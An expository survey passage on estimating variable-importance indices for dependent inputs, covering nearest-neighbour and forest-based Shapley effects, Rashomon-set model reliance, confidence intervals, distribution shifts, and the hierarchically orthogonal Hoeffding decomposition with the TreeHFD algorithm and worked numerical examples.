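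Joint distributions with the same correlation can give very different indices, so a better estimate of the correlation is not enough when the inputs may not be normal. Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, proposed estimators that do not assume any family of distributions and need only a sample of inputs and the outputs of f. The three researchers believe these were the first such estimators of Shapley effects.

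For each group of inputs, the method needs the output variance that remains once the inputs outside the group are known. Rows that nearly agree on the known inputs take the place of conditional draws. The analyst

1. picks a row at random;
2. finds the two other rows whose known inputs are closest to it;
3. computes the variance of the output over the three rows;
4. repeats this for many rows and averages the results.

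For example, let f = x1 + x2, let x2 be known, and let the three rows (x1, x2) be (0.8, 0.50), (−0.3, 0.48) and (0.6, 0.53). Their outputs are 1.30, 0.18 and 1.13, with a variance of 0.36. A second version of the method sets x2 to exactly 0.50 in all three rows and runs the model again, which gives a variance of 0.34. With a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of f given x2 is 0.75. One set of three rows estimates this very roughly, but the average over many sets comes close.

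Broto and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true Shapley effects as the sample grows, provided that f is bounded and the inputs have a bounded joint density that is continuous almost everywhere. Some inputs may be categorical, but the density condition excludes exact constraints among continuous inputs, such as the soil percentages that must sum to 100.

Convergence can be slow. Under stronger smoothness conditions, the guaranteed error for a group shrinks roughly as N^(−1/(2k)), where N is the number of rows and k is the number of known inputs. Halving that error takes four times as many rows with one known input, but about 260,000 times as many with nine, because close neighbours are rare in nine dimensions.

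The method did far better than this in a test with the sum of ten correlated normal inputs. When Broto and colleagues knew the joint law, the typical error of one Shapley effect was about 0.024. When they had only a sample of 10,000 rows, it was about 0.026 if they ran the model on new combinations of inputs and 0.027 if they did not. The ten effects average 0.1, so the error was already considerable with the joint law known, and using a sample added little to it. The theorem does not cover this case because a sum of normal inputs is not bounded.

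They also applied the method to 1,041 records of ozone concentration with nine inputs, including an official temperature forecast and an ozone forecast from a fluid-mechanics model. The method requires the output to be an exact function of the inputs, which measured ozone is not, so they trained three models (boosted trees, a generalised linear model and a random forest) and analysed their fitted values. In all three, the two forecasts had by far the largest Shapley effects.

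One of their checks suggests caution about the sample size. Fitted values are a function of the inputs, so the inputs explain 100% of their variance. The nearest-neighbour method estimated between 90% and 93%, which Broto and colleagues take as a sign that the models do not overfit. The shortfall is the method's own error, with about a thousand rows in nine dimensions. Their estimate that the inputs explain 57% of the variance of measured ozone is probably too low for the same reason.

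### Shapley effects from a forest

A random forest finds similar rows in another way. Its trees group rows mainly by the features that help to predict the target, so irrelevant features do less to drive similar rows apart. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2021), in *SHAFF*, used this to estimate Shapley effects from a single forest:

1. Fit a forest to the features and the target.
2. Draw a few hundred groups of features, favouring those that often occur together along a path through a tree, and add the complement of each group.
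3. Estimate the variance that each group explains by ignoring the trees' splits on all other features, much as the Sobol-MDA does when it removes one feature.
4. Find the Shapley effects by weighted least squares, as Kernel SHAP does, with weights that compensate for the favoured groups.

A path that splits on x5, then x3, then x2 counts once for each of the groups {x5}, {x3, x5} and {x2, x3, x5}. Features near the top of many trees therefore appear in many of the sampled groups.

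Bénard and colleagues compared SHAFF with two other methods on simulated data with known Shapley effects. The first, SAGE, fills in missing features under the product law. The second, from Williamson and Feng's *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020), trains a new model for every sampled group of features. The table gives the absolute errors summed over all features.

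| Method | Linear target, 15 features | Linear target, 100 features | Target with interactions, 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAFF | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| SAGE | 0.33 | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| Retraining for every group | 0.64 | 1.17 | 0.24 |

SHAFF has the smallest error in every column, but each method used 500 groups in this comparison. Williamson and Feng recommend twice as many groups as rows, which would be 6,000 in the first column. When Bénard and colleagues combined retraining with SHAFF's way of choosing groups, retraining's errors fell to 0.23 and 0.13 on the two 15-feature tests, slightly below SHAFF's. SHAFF's gain in accuracy over retraining therefore comes from its choice of groups, while ignoring splits saves computing time.

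The forest's fit also limits SHAFF's accuracy. In the first test, the features explain 95% of the target's variance, but the forest explained about 86%. SHAFF makes its estimated effects add up to the forest's figure, so at least 0.09 of its total error of 0.25 comes from the forest's fit.

Bénard and colleagues prove that SHAFF converges to the true Shapley effects even when features are strongly dependent. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the number of sampled groups grow faster than the number of rows multiplied by the number of trees. In the first test, that product was 1.5 million, and SHAFF sampled 500 groups. The support for SHAFF at its usual settings therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

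### Equally good models that disagree

Broto and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour method to compute Shapley effects of fitted models, whereas SHAFF estimates how much of the target's own variance each feature explains. An index of the data-generating process replaces the model f with the true regression function m. The two kinds of index agree if f equals m, but a sample cannot establish that they are equal.

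When features are correlated, models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree. Broto and colleagues had been reassured by the agreement of their three ozone models, reasoning that disagreement would be a sign that some were inaccurate. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) studied such disagreement using model reliance, a form of permutation importance that divides the expected loss after a feature is shuffled by the ordinary expected loss. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature does not change the expected loss.

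Suppose the target is x1 plus noise of variance 1, and x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.95. The table compares four models under squared loss.

| Model | Expected loss | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 | Conditional reliance on x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 1.03 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| 0.95·x2 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 1.00 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 1.10 | 8.09 | 2.73 | 1.35 |

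On 100 test rows, the difference in loss between the models x1 and 0.95·x2 has a standard error of about 0.06, so an analyst could easily choose the wrong one. The analyst would conclude that x2 is irrelevant from the first model, or that x1 is irrelevant from the third.

Fisher and colleagues therefore report a range. They fix a class of models and a tolerance, keep every model whose expected loss exceeds a reference model's by no more than the tolerance, and find the lowest and highest reliance among them. They call this range model class reliance. They call the set of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. In the example, reliance on x1 runs from about 1.0 to 8.1 among linear models whose loss is within 0.1 of the best.

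Most of that width comes from information the two features share. The last column shows the result of exchanging x1 only between rows with the same x2. This measures how much a model relies on the information x1 adds to x2, and the four models differ much less on it. Exact matches are rare for continuous features, so Fisher and colleagues suggest exchanging residuals instead, as in conditional permutation.

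They applied the unconditional range to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The formula is secret, but the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. They fitted a flexible class of models to these scores and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on these features exactly as much as COMPAS does, and nobody outside the company can check that assumption.

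*Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* applies the same idea to reoffending itself, examining 350 nearly optimal models that predict whether a person reoffends within two years. SHAP values ranked race as important in the single best model, but its average importance across the 350 models was not significantly different from zero. Age was least important in the best model but moderately important overall. For a criminologist, the wider set is more informative because it shows that accurate prediction does not require race. The best model still uses race, so this finding does not justify its use in court.

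The models being compared also have to be varied enough to reveal disagreement. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing*, a study of mental health in Indian informal settlements, compares SHAP rankings across its three best tree-based models because statistical tests could not always distinguish the leading models. All three use boosted trees, so agreement among them would be weak evidence of how a neural network or a linear model would rank the same features.

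A simpler check is to compute importance measures directly on the data and compare them with those of the trained model. Iooss, Chabridon and Pelamatti (2023) recommend this diagnostic in *Global Importance Measures for Machine Learning Model Interpretability, an Overview*. A large discrepancy can be a sign of a poor model, but the measures computed on the data are also estimates and need error bars.

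### Confidence intervals for the process

The simplest process index is the share of the target's variance that a group of features explains, Var(E[Z | x_A]) / Var(Z). An obvious way to estimate it is to train a model m̂ on those features and use the variance of its predictions as the numerator, but any error in m̂ then affects the estimate. For the two-input sum with a correlation of 0.5 and no noise, the best prediction from x1 is 1.5·x1, and the index is 0.75. A learning algorithm that shrinks its predictions by 10%, as many do, gives 1.35·x1 and an index of 0.61.

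Dette and Han (2026), in *Efficient estimation of measures of functional dependence*, use the Sobol' index to illustrate a general correction. It adds the average of the efficient influence function, which describes how a small change in the data-generating process would change the index. For the variance of the best prediction, the correction turns the average of m̂² into the average of

m̂² + 2·m̂·(Z − m̂) = Z² − (Z − m̂)²

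After subtracting the squared mean of Z and dividing by its variance, the estimate becomes

1 − (mean squared error of m̂) / Var(Z)

This is the familiar R². In the example it gives 0.7425, because the error in m̂ now enters only through its square.

The correction has to be computed on rows that were not used to train m̂, because a model's error on its training rows is usually smaller than its error on new ones. Cross-fitting does this while still using every row. The analyst splits the rows into several parts, trains on all but one, evaluates on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. If the error of m̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), its square shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling error, and the usual confidence interval is valid. The estimate then also has the smallest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples.

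Dette and Han contrast this with estimators of dependence based on ranks and nearest neighbours, whose bias can shrink more slowly than the sampling error, especially when x has more than three dimensions. An interval around such an estimate can then miss the true value far too often, however many rows the analyst collects. Shapley effects estimated from nearest neighbours may have the same problem, because the convergence rates that Broto and colleagues guarantee for them are slow.

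Williamson and Feng had already used cross-fitting to build confidence intervals for Shapley shares of a process. The value of a group is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from its features, by R² or another measure. The analyst samples groups, trains a model for each different group, estimates its accuracy by cross-fitting and finds the shares by least squares. With n rows and γ·n sampled groups, the variance of an estimated share is approximately

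(variance from the rows + variance from the groups / γ) / n

Sampling more groups reduces only the second part, so a number of groups proportional to n is enough. Many of the draws are repeats, because the sampling favours very small and very large groups.

Williamson and Feng tested the intervals on simulated data with 200 features, of which only x1, x3 and x5 affect the target. Four others are correlated with one of these. They simulated 1,000 data sets of each size, from 500 to 4,000 rows, and the coverage of the 95% intervals approached 95% as the samples grew. The tests almost always detected the three relevant features but seldom the correlated ones, whose true shares are small. The largest of those shares, 0.04, belongs to a feature with a correlation of 0.7 with x1. Shapley's rule still credits features that have no effect of their own, and an interval for a process index does not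 remove that credit. Williamson and Feng warn against reading the shares as causal.

When a feature's true share is zero, part of the estimated variance vanishes and an ordinary test would produce too many false positives. One solution is to split the data and test whether the share exceeds a small threshold.

In a second study they predicted deaths in hospital from 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features, once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. They measured accuracy as the probability that a patient who died receives a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Each analysis took two hours and required training models for only 119 different groups of features. The feature rankings from the two methods had a Kendall correlation of 0.71, meaning about 86% of pairs of features were in the same order. When they ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value instead, the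 correlation was 0.37, or about 69% of pairs.

Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP values are a poor substitute for process importance. However, the trees and the networks may use different features, so for an auditor the disagreement is not an error in SHAP. Williamson and Feng's intervals were wide, and the two analyses gave first place to different summaries of the same measurement, a score of consciousness.

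They considered valid inference for a single patient difficult, if not impossible. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) returns to the problem and notes that standard SHAP methods and software provide no inference for SHAP values or their powers, such as the mean square.

### Correlation and retraining

An index can be estimated precisely and still mislead a scientist. Correlation between features lowers the variance lost by dropping one of them, even if that feature's role in the process stays the same. Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman call this correlation distortion. To correct it, they keep the true regression function but compute the lost variance as if the feature were independent of the others. For the two-input sum, this gives 1 at every correlation.

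This remedy requires estimating the regression function at combinations of features for which there are few data. In a linear regression on 100 rows with noise of variance 1, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(100·(1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. The standard error is 0.10 without correlation, 0.23 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.71 at 0.99. At 0.99, a 95% interval centred on a true coefficient of 1 runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. The correlation therefore no longer distorts the index but makes it very hard to estimate. Without the assumption of linearity, the data may not determine the index at all.

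An interval for the permutation importance of one trained model usually reflects only the choice of test rows, although a different training sample would have produced a different model. Christoph Molnar and co-authors treat partial dependence and permutation importance as estimates of quantities defined by the data-generating process, and they retrain the model on resampled data to see how much the results vary.

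The retrained models share most of their training rows, so their results vary less than independent results would. Dividing the variance between them by the number of models r therefore gives an interval that is too narrow. A standard correction multiplies that variance by 1/r + n_test/n_train instead of 1/r. With ten models, each trained on 80% of the rows and tested on the rest, the factor is 0.35 instead of 0.10, which makes the interval almost twice as wide. Retraining cannot reveal a bias that all the models share, such as the shrinkage in the earlier example.

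### If the joint law changes

All these intervals apply to the population the sample came from. That population may change, for example if a lender attracts younger applicants or a river carries larger floods. The analyst has no data from the new conditions but can ask how much the results would change under a plausible shift.

In 2015 Paul Lemaître and co-authors proposed such a method for reliability studies, where the output of interest is the probability of a failure. The analyst changes one property of an input's distribution, such as its mean, while keeping the new density as close as possible to the old one. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. For a change of mean, the closest density is the old one multiplied by e^(λx) and rescaled, where λ sets the size of the shift. If the input is standard normal,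 only its mean changes.

The method needs no new model runs, because the analyst can give more weight to existing runs whose inputs are more likely under the new distribution. To raise the mean of a standard normal input by δ, the analyst gives each run the weight e^(δx − δ²/2), where x is the run's value of that input. Larger shifts leave less usable information, so 1,000 weighted runs are about as informative as 780 unweighted runs when δ is 0.5, but only 18 when δ is 2.

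*Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* offers a method for interpreting both simulators and trained models. The analyst specifies new input quantiles, such as a higher median, and looks for the distribution with those quantiles that is closest to the original in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. The method preserves the dependence structure of the inputs.

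The exact solution can look odd. If the median of a standard normal input has to rise from 0 to 0.5, the smallest change moves every value between 0 and 0.5 up to 0.5 and leaves all other values unchanged, which puts about 19% of the probability at exactly 0.5. The paper smooths such solutions with increasing polynomials and reports case studies from engineering and machine learning to show that the computation is practical.

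When inputs are dependent, reweighting runs measures a different effect from moving values. The table shows the effect of raising the mean of x1 by 0.5 in the two-input sum, where the inputs have a correlation of 0.5.

| Change | Mean of x2 | Mean output | Probability that the output exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |
| Reweight the runs by x1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.7% |
| Move the values of x1 only | 0 | 0.5 | 7.4% |

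Reweighting gives more weight to rows with a high x1, which also tend to have a high x2. It suits a change in the mix of cases, such as when a lender gets new applicants. Moving the values suits a change to x1 alone, such as when a sensor starts to read too high. In the unused-input example, raising the mean of x2 by reweighting raises the mean output by 0.25, while moving the values of x2 has no effect.

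Both methods show how the outputs of f would respond, but not whether its predictions would still be accurate. If the relation between the inputs and the target changes too, f can give stable outputs that are wrong.

### Attributing uncertainty to features

A doctor or lender may want to know why a model is unsure about a case, which is a different question from why it predicts a high risk. A prediction can be uncertain because of noise, the variation in the target that would remain even if the analyst knew the process exactly, or because of lack of knowledge, which comes from having too few data to determine the process. Researchers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the process, the variance of the target for given features x splits into the two sources:

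Var(Z | x) = E[ Var(Z | x, θ) ] + Var( E[Z | x, θ] )

The outer expectation and variance are over the values of θ that remain plausible given the data. The analyst can attribute either part to features by applying Shapley's rule to that part instead of the prediction. In 2023 David Watson and co-authors did this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that also applies to categorical outcomes.

Noise can depend on a feature that has no effect on the prediction, so an explanation of the prediction alone can omit the feature that makes it unreliable. Suppose Z = x1 + x2·e, where x1, x2 and e are independent standard normal variables. The best prediction of Z from x1 and x2 is x1, and the noise has variance x2², which averages 1. For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the prediction is 1, due entirely to x1. The noise variance is 4, and x2 accounts for all of the excess of 3 over the average.

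Lack of knowledge often comes from an unusual combination of features. Take a linear regression without an intercept, fitted to 100 rows with noise of variance 1 and two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.5. In large samples the variance of the prediction due to the estimated coefficients is approximately

(x1² + x2² − x1·x2) / 75

The variance averages 0.02 over the joint distribution. It is 0.013 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, but 0.04 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, because few training rows have features this large with opposite signs. Learning only that x1 = 1, or only that x2 = −1, leaves the expected variance at 0.02. The excess of 0.02 over the average at the second point therefore comes entirely from the combination of the two values, and Shapley's rule gives each feature 0.01.

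The results here also depend on the choice between the joint law and the product law. Under the product law, the average variance is 0.027, because independent draws produce more of the unusual combinations, and each feature receives only 0.007. More training rows with features of opposite sign would reduce this uncertainty but not the noise, which an analyst can reduce only by measuring the target more precisely or finding features that explain more of it.

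## A unique decomposition for dependent inputs, 2023 to 2026

Most of the methods so far divide a single number, such as a variance or a prediction, among the inputs. An analyst can instead divide the function f into terms, as Hoeffding did, and derive the numbers from the terms. For dependent inputs, Stone and Hooker had already specified that the terms should satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. But the best-known proof that such terms exist excluded even correlated normal inputs, and analysts had no practical way to compute the terms from a sample.

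### The theorem and its two conditions

Il Idrissi and colleagues proved in a 2023 preprint on dependent inputs that, if the inputs meet two conditions, every f with finite output variance has exactly one decomposition into hierarchically orthogonal terms. The *Journal of Multivariate Analysis* published the paper in 2025.

The first condition is that no group of inputs determines another group unless the first contains the second. More precisely, if a quantity can be computed from each of two groups separately, it must also be computable from the inputs they share. The vineyard model's soil percentages fail this condition. So do two inputs that always have the same sign, since each determines the other's sign, even if it determines nothing else about it.

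The second condition rules out degenerate dependence. For two inputs, it requires their maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of x1 can have with any function of x2, to be below 1. If the inputs are jointly normal, the maximal correlation equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so the theorem covers the two-input sum and the unused-input example whenever the correlation is strictly between −1 and 1.

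With more inputs, the condition limits the dependence between all groups together, and it is stricter than its description suggests. For three normal inputs with the same positive correlation between each pair, it holds only if that correlation is below 1/3, a moderate level for real data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Later work shows that for binary inputs, the decomposition is unique whenever every combination of values is possible, however strong the dependence.

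### Angles between spaces of functions

The proof treats functions as vectors. The cosine of the angle between two functions with mean zero is their correlation, so uncorrelated functions are at right angles. The functions of each group of inputs form a space, and the space for a pair of inputs contains the spaces for each of the two inputs.

Il Idrissi and colleagues build the terms' spaces from the smallest group upwards:

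1. The space for the empty group contains the constants.
2. The space for x1 contains the functions of x1 that are at right angles to the constants, which are those with mean zero. The other single inputs work the same way.
3. The space for a pair contains the functions of both inputs that are at right angles to everything in the spaces from steps 1 and 2.
4. Larger groups follow the same rule, one size at a time.

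This construction could fail if two of the spaces were too close together. A function might then have two different decompositions, or only a sequence of approximate ones that doesn't converge to an exact decomposition. The proof therefore uses an angle between every two groups of inputs. The cosine of this angle is the highest correlation between a function of one group and a function of the other, after removing from both functions whatever the groups' shared inputs can predict.

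The researchers put these cosines into a matrix with a row and a column for each of the 2^d groups. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are the cosines with a minus sign. The second condition requires this matrix to be positive definite, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is above zero. Then, for any choice of one function g_A from each space,

E[ (Σ g_A)² ] ≥ λ · Σ E[ g_A² ]

If the functions g_A add up to zero, the left side of the inequality is zero, so every g_A must be zero. The term-by-term differences between any two decompositions of f add up to zero, so each difference is zero and the decompositions are the same. The inequality also rules out the missing limits.

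When λ is small, the terms can be far larger than f and nearly cancel. For example, if f = x1 − x2 and the inputs are normal with a correlation of 0.99, λ is 0.01. The unique terms are x1 and −x2, each with a variance of 1, but the output variance is only 0.02. Each input therefore has a structural contribution of 50 times the output variance and a correlative contribution of −49.5 times. These still add up to a share of one half for each input, but a small error in the estimated correlation would change both contributions greatly.

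### Oblique projection

The conditional expectation of f given x1 is an orthogonal projection. It is the function of x1 closest to f, just as the foot of a perpendicular from a point to a line is the closest point on that line. An oblique projection reaches the line at a slant instead. For example, if two roads cross at 53 degrees, any address can be located by a distance from the crossing along the first road and then a distance parallel to the second. Dropping perpendiculars from the address onto the two roads gives different distances from the crossing.

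The terms of the new decomposition are oblique projections. Write M_A[f] for the sum of all the terms whose inputs belong to group A. Then inclusion-exclusion works as in Hoeffding's formula, with M in place of the conditional expectation:

f_A = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) · M_B[f]

where the sum runs over the subsets B of A. The conditional expectation E[Y | x1] keeps the term for x1 and also whatever x1 predicts about the other terms. M_1[f] drops the other terms completely.

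Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the two formulas agree for every f only if the inputs are independent, although they can agree for a particular function of dependent inputs. So with dependent inputs, the inclusion-exclusion terms built from conditional expectations, which many Shapley methods use, are generally not the hierarchically orthogonal terms. The new formula is of little help in computing the orthogonal terms, because M_B[f] is itself defined by them. Il Idrissi and colleagues name estimation as the first obstacle to using their theorem.

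### A worked example with two binary inputs

With two binary inputs, a few equations determine the terms of the decomposition. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree with probability 0.8, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The output f = x1 AND x2 is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.4 and its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

1. The term for x1 must average to zero, so it equals a when x1 = 1 and −a when x1 = 0. By symmetry, the term for x2 uses the same number a.
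2. The pair term must average to zero for each value of either input. This forces it to take one value, u, whenever the inputs agree and another, v, whenever they differ, with 0.8·u + 0.2·v = 0. So v = −4u.
3. The terms must add up to f. When both inputs are 1, 0.4 + 2a + u = 1. When both are 0, 0.4 − 2a + u = 0.
4. Adding the two equations gives u = 0.1, so v = −0.4, and subtracting them gives a = 0.25.

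| x1, x2 | Probability | Mean | Term for x1 | Term for x2 | Pair term | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 |

The term for each input has variance 0.25² = 0.0625, which is its structural contribution. The covariance of the two terms is 0.6 × 0.0625 = 0.0375, which is the correlative contribution of each. The pair term has variance 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04 and is uncorrelated with the other two. The contributions sum to 2 × (0.0625 + 0.0375) + 0.04 = 0.24.

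The conditional expectation of the output is 0.8 when x1 = 1 and 0 when x1 = 0, which is 0.4 above or below the mean of 0.4. The term for x1 accounts for 0.25 of this difference. The remaining 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 is the part of the other input's term that x1 predicts.

The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of agreement. When agreement is 0.5, the inputs are independent and each of the three terms accounts for a third of the variance.

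| Probability of agreement | Output variance | Structural, each input | Correlative, each input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.2494 | 0.0625 | 0.0563 | 0.0119 |

At an agreement of 0.8, each input has 42% of the variance and the interaction has 17%. At 0.95, the interaction has only 5%. If the inputs always agreed, AND would equal their average, which is a plain sum with no interaction. The decomposition therefore measures interaction only over the input combinations that occur. An engineer who expects the inputs to disagree more often in future would underestimate the interaction by relying on these shares.

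### Indices for pure interaction and for dependence

Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend the structural and correlative contributions when the dependence is inherent to the phenomenon being studied. They define two other indices to separate the effect of the function from the effect of the dependence.

The pure interaction index of a group is its Sobol' index under the product law, multiplied by the output variance under the joint law. In the AND example, it is 0.24/3 = 0.08 for each input and for the pair. For a single input, the index measures a main effect, so the name is confusing. For a trained model, the index depends on outputs at combinations of features that may be missing from the training data.

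A group's dependence index is the variance of the difference between the oblique and orthogonal projections of f onto the group's space. For x1 in the AND example, the oblique projection is ±0.25 and the orthogonal projection is ±0.40, so the index is 0.15² = 0.0225. The index for x2 is the same. The pair's index is zero because its space is orthogonal to the others.

The pure interaction indices alone add up to the full variance of 0.24, so the dependence indices are not shares of that variance. The dependence index also does not identify which inputs f uses. In the unused-input example with a correlation of 0.5, it is 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

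Il Idrissi and colleagues state that the dependence indices are all zero if and only if the inputs are independent. Their proof requires the indices to be zero for every f, and the equivalence can fail for a single f. Suppose the two binary inputs agree with probability 0.8 as before, but f is 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. Knowing one input then gives no information about the output, so both single-input terms are zero. The dependence indices are also all zero, although the inputs have a correlation of 0.6. An analyst therefore cannot use the indices of one model to test whether its inputs are independent.

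### What the word "unique" covers

The theorem gives one decomposition for each f and joint law only once a space of functions is chosen for each group of inputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues choose the functions orthogonal to those of the smaller groups. They note that other spaces could also complete the decomposition and would lead to different terms, so they call their version "orthocanonical".

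In the earlier example of x1·x2, how the variance is divided depends heavily on the choice of decomposition. Terms that average to zero under the product law give all the variance to the pair, while the hierarchically orthogonal terms give most of it to the single inputs. Both sets of terms add up to f, and each is unique under its own rule.

The main argument for hierarchical orthogonality is that it assigns to a larger group of inputs only what smaller groups cannot explain. The decomposition then often has few terms, each involving one or two inputs, so people can plot them. This is useful for describing f compactly on realistic data. The product-law terms may be more useful for understanding how the formula combines its inputs, because hierarchical orthogonality can add single-input terms that come from the correlation between inputs rather than from the formula.

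### TreeHFD: decomposing tree ensembles

In 2020 Benjamin Lengerich and co-authors computed such terms for tree ensembles, but their method needs the density of the inputs. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, removed this requirement. His algorithm, TreeHFD, uses the fact that a decision tree gives the same prediction everywhere inside each of its cells. For each tree in the ensemble, it

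1. collects all the values at which the tree splits each feature, which cut the feature's range into intervals;
2. crosses the intervals of different features to form a grid, usually finer than the tree's own cells;
3. gives each term one unknown number for each cell of its grid, so that the term for a pair has one number for each combination of intervals;
4. chooses the numbers by least squares, so that the terms add up to the tree's predictions and each term averages to zero, over the data, within every interval or cell of a smaller group.

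Adding the terms over all the trees gives the decomposition of the ensemble. The AND function is a small tree with one split on each input. TreeHFD would produce exactly the terms in the table above if it were applied to 1,000 rows with 400, 100, 100 and 400 in the four cells.

TreeHFD needs only averages within cells and never estimates the density at a point. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of rows but exponentially with the depth of the trees, so it suits boosted ensembles, which add up many shallow trees, better than random forests, whose trees are deep. For forests, Bénard cuts off the deeper splits before the calculation. By default, TreeHFD computes only the terms for single features and pairs of features.

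Bénard proves that, for a fixed ensemble, the estimated terms converge as the sample grows. The proof assumes the analyst allows interactions up to the full depth of the trees, so it does not cover the default setting for trees with more than two levels. Hierarchical orthogonality holds exactly within each tree but only approximately for the whole ensemble, because the trees have different grids. The approximation is good if the density of the inputs changes little inside a cell.

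A feature that a tree never uses gets no term in that tree's decomposition, even if it is correlated with features the tree does use. Bénard calls this causal variable selection, but it describes what the tree computes, because an ensemble may use a feature only as a proxy for another.

### TreeHFD and TreeSHAP

Bénard compared TreeHFD with TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm that computes SHAP values for tree ensembles and has an extension for interactions. His simulated data have six normal features, each pair with a correlation of 0.5, and the target

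sin(2π·x1) + x1·x2 + x3·x4 + noise

This correlation is above the limit of 1/3, so the second condition of Il Idrissi and colleagues fails, but Bénard could still write down the exact terms. He trained 100 trees on 5,000 rows with XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimated term. TreeSHAP appears three times because Bénard compared its output with three decompositions.

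| Term | TreeHFD against the Hoeffding terms | TreeSHAP against the Hoeffding terms | TreeSHAP against product-law Shapley terms | TreeSHAP against joint-law Shapley terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| x2 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| x3 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| x3 and x4 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The true term for x3 and x4 has a variance of 0.45, so an error of 0.04 is small and one of 0.27 is more than half the variance. These errors include the trained ensemble's own error, because Bénard took the exact terms from the target's formula. With a random forest instead of boosted trees, TreeHFD's error for this pair rose to 0.29.

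As expected, TreeHFD does better at estimating the Hoeffding terms, which it was designed to estimate. More interestingly, TreeSHAP comes closer to those terms than to either of the Shapley decompositions it is supposed to approximate, except for x2 in the product-law column. Bénard concludes that TreeSHAP is strongly connected to the Hoeffding decomposition. The evidence is experimental, and no theorem yet establishes when the connection holds.

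He also decomposed XGBoost models for nine public data sets. Single-feature and pair terms together left 0.1% to 3% of the variance in the model's output unexplained. For the seven data sets with figures for both methods, the largest correlation between a pair term and one of its single-feature terms was at most 0.07 with TreeHFD and between 0.13 and 0.85 with TreeSHAP. The least-squares step in TreeHFD pushes these correlations towards zero, so the low values show that the algorithm works as intended but not that its terms explain the model better.

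Stability is a fairer comparison, because neither method is designed specifically for it. Bénard measured how much a term varies among neighbouring rows, and TreeHFD's terms varied less than TreeSHAP's on all nine data sets. On California house prices, TreeHFD's term for longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which TreeSHAP hardly shows. Stability matters to an applicant or a patient because an explanation that changes sharply after a tiny change in the data is hard to trust.

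On a nutrition data set, the XGBoost model explained only 20% of the target's variance, while TreeHFD explained all but 3% of the variance of the model's output. TreeHFD's terms therefore describe the model well but are weak evidence about nutrition.

### An exact formula for categorical inputs

TreeHFD works only for trees. For binary inputs, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, found an explicit building block for each group A that works for any model:

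ψ_A(x) = (−1)^(sum of the inputs in A) / ( 2^|A| · p_A(x_A) )

Here p_A is the probability of the values that the inputs in A take. Dividing by this probability produces hierarchical orthogonality. When we average ψ_A over the joint distribution, the probability cancels and leaves a sum of +1s and −1s. This sum is zero over the two values of any one input in A.

In the AND example, ψ_1 is 1 when x1 = 0 and −1 when x1 = 1. The block for the pair, ψ_12, is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 when the inputs agree and −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5 when they differ. Multiplying ψ_1 and ψ_2 by −0.25 and ψ_12 by 0.16 gives the terms found earlier. In general, the analyst finds these multipliers by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each group.

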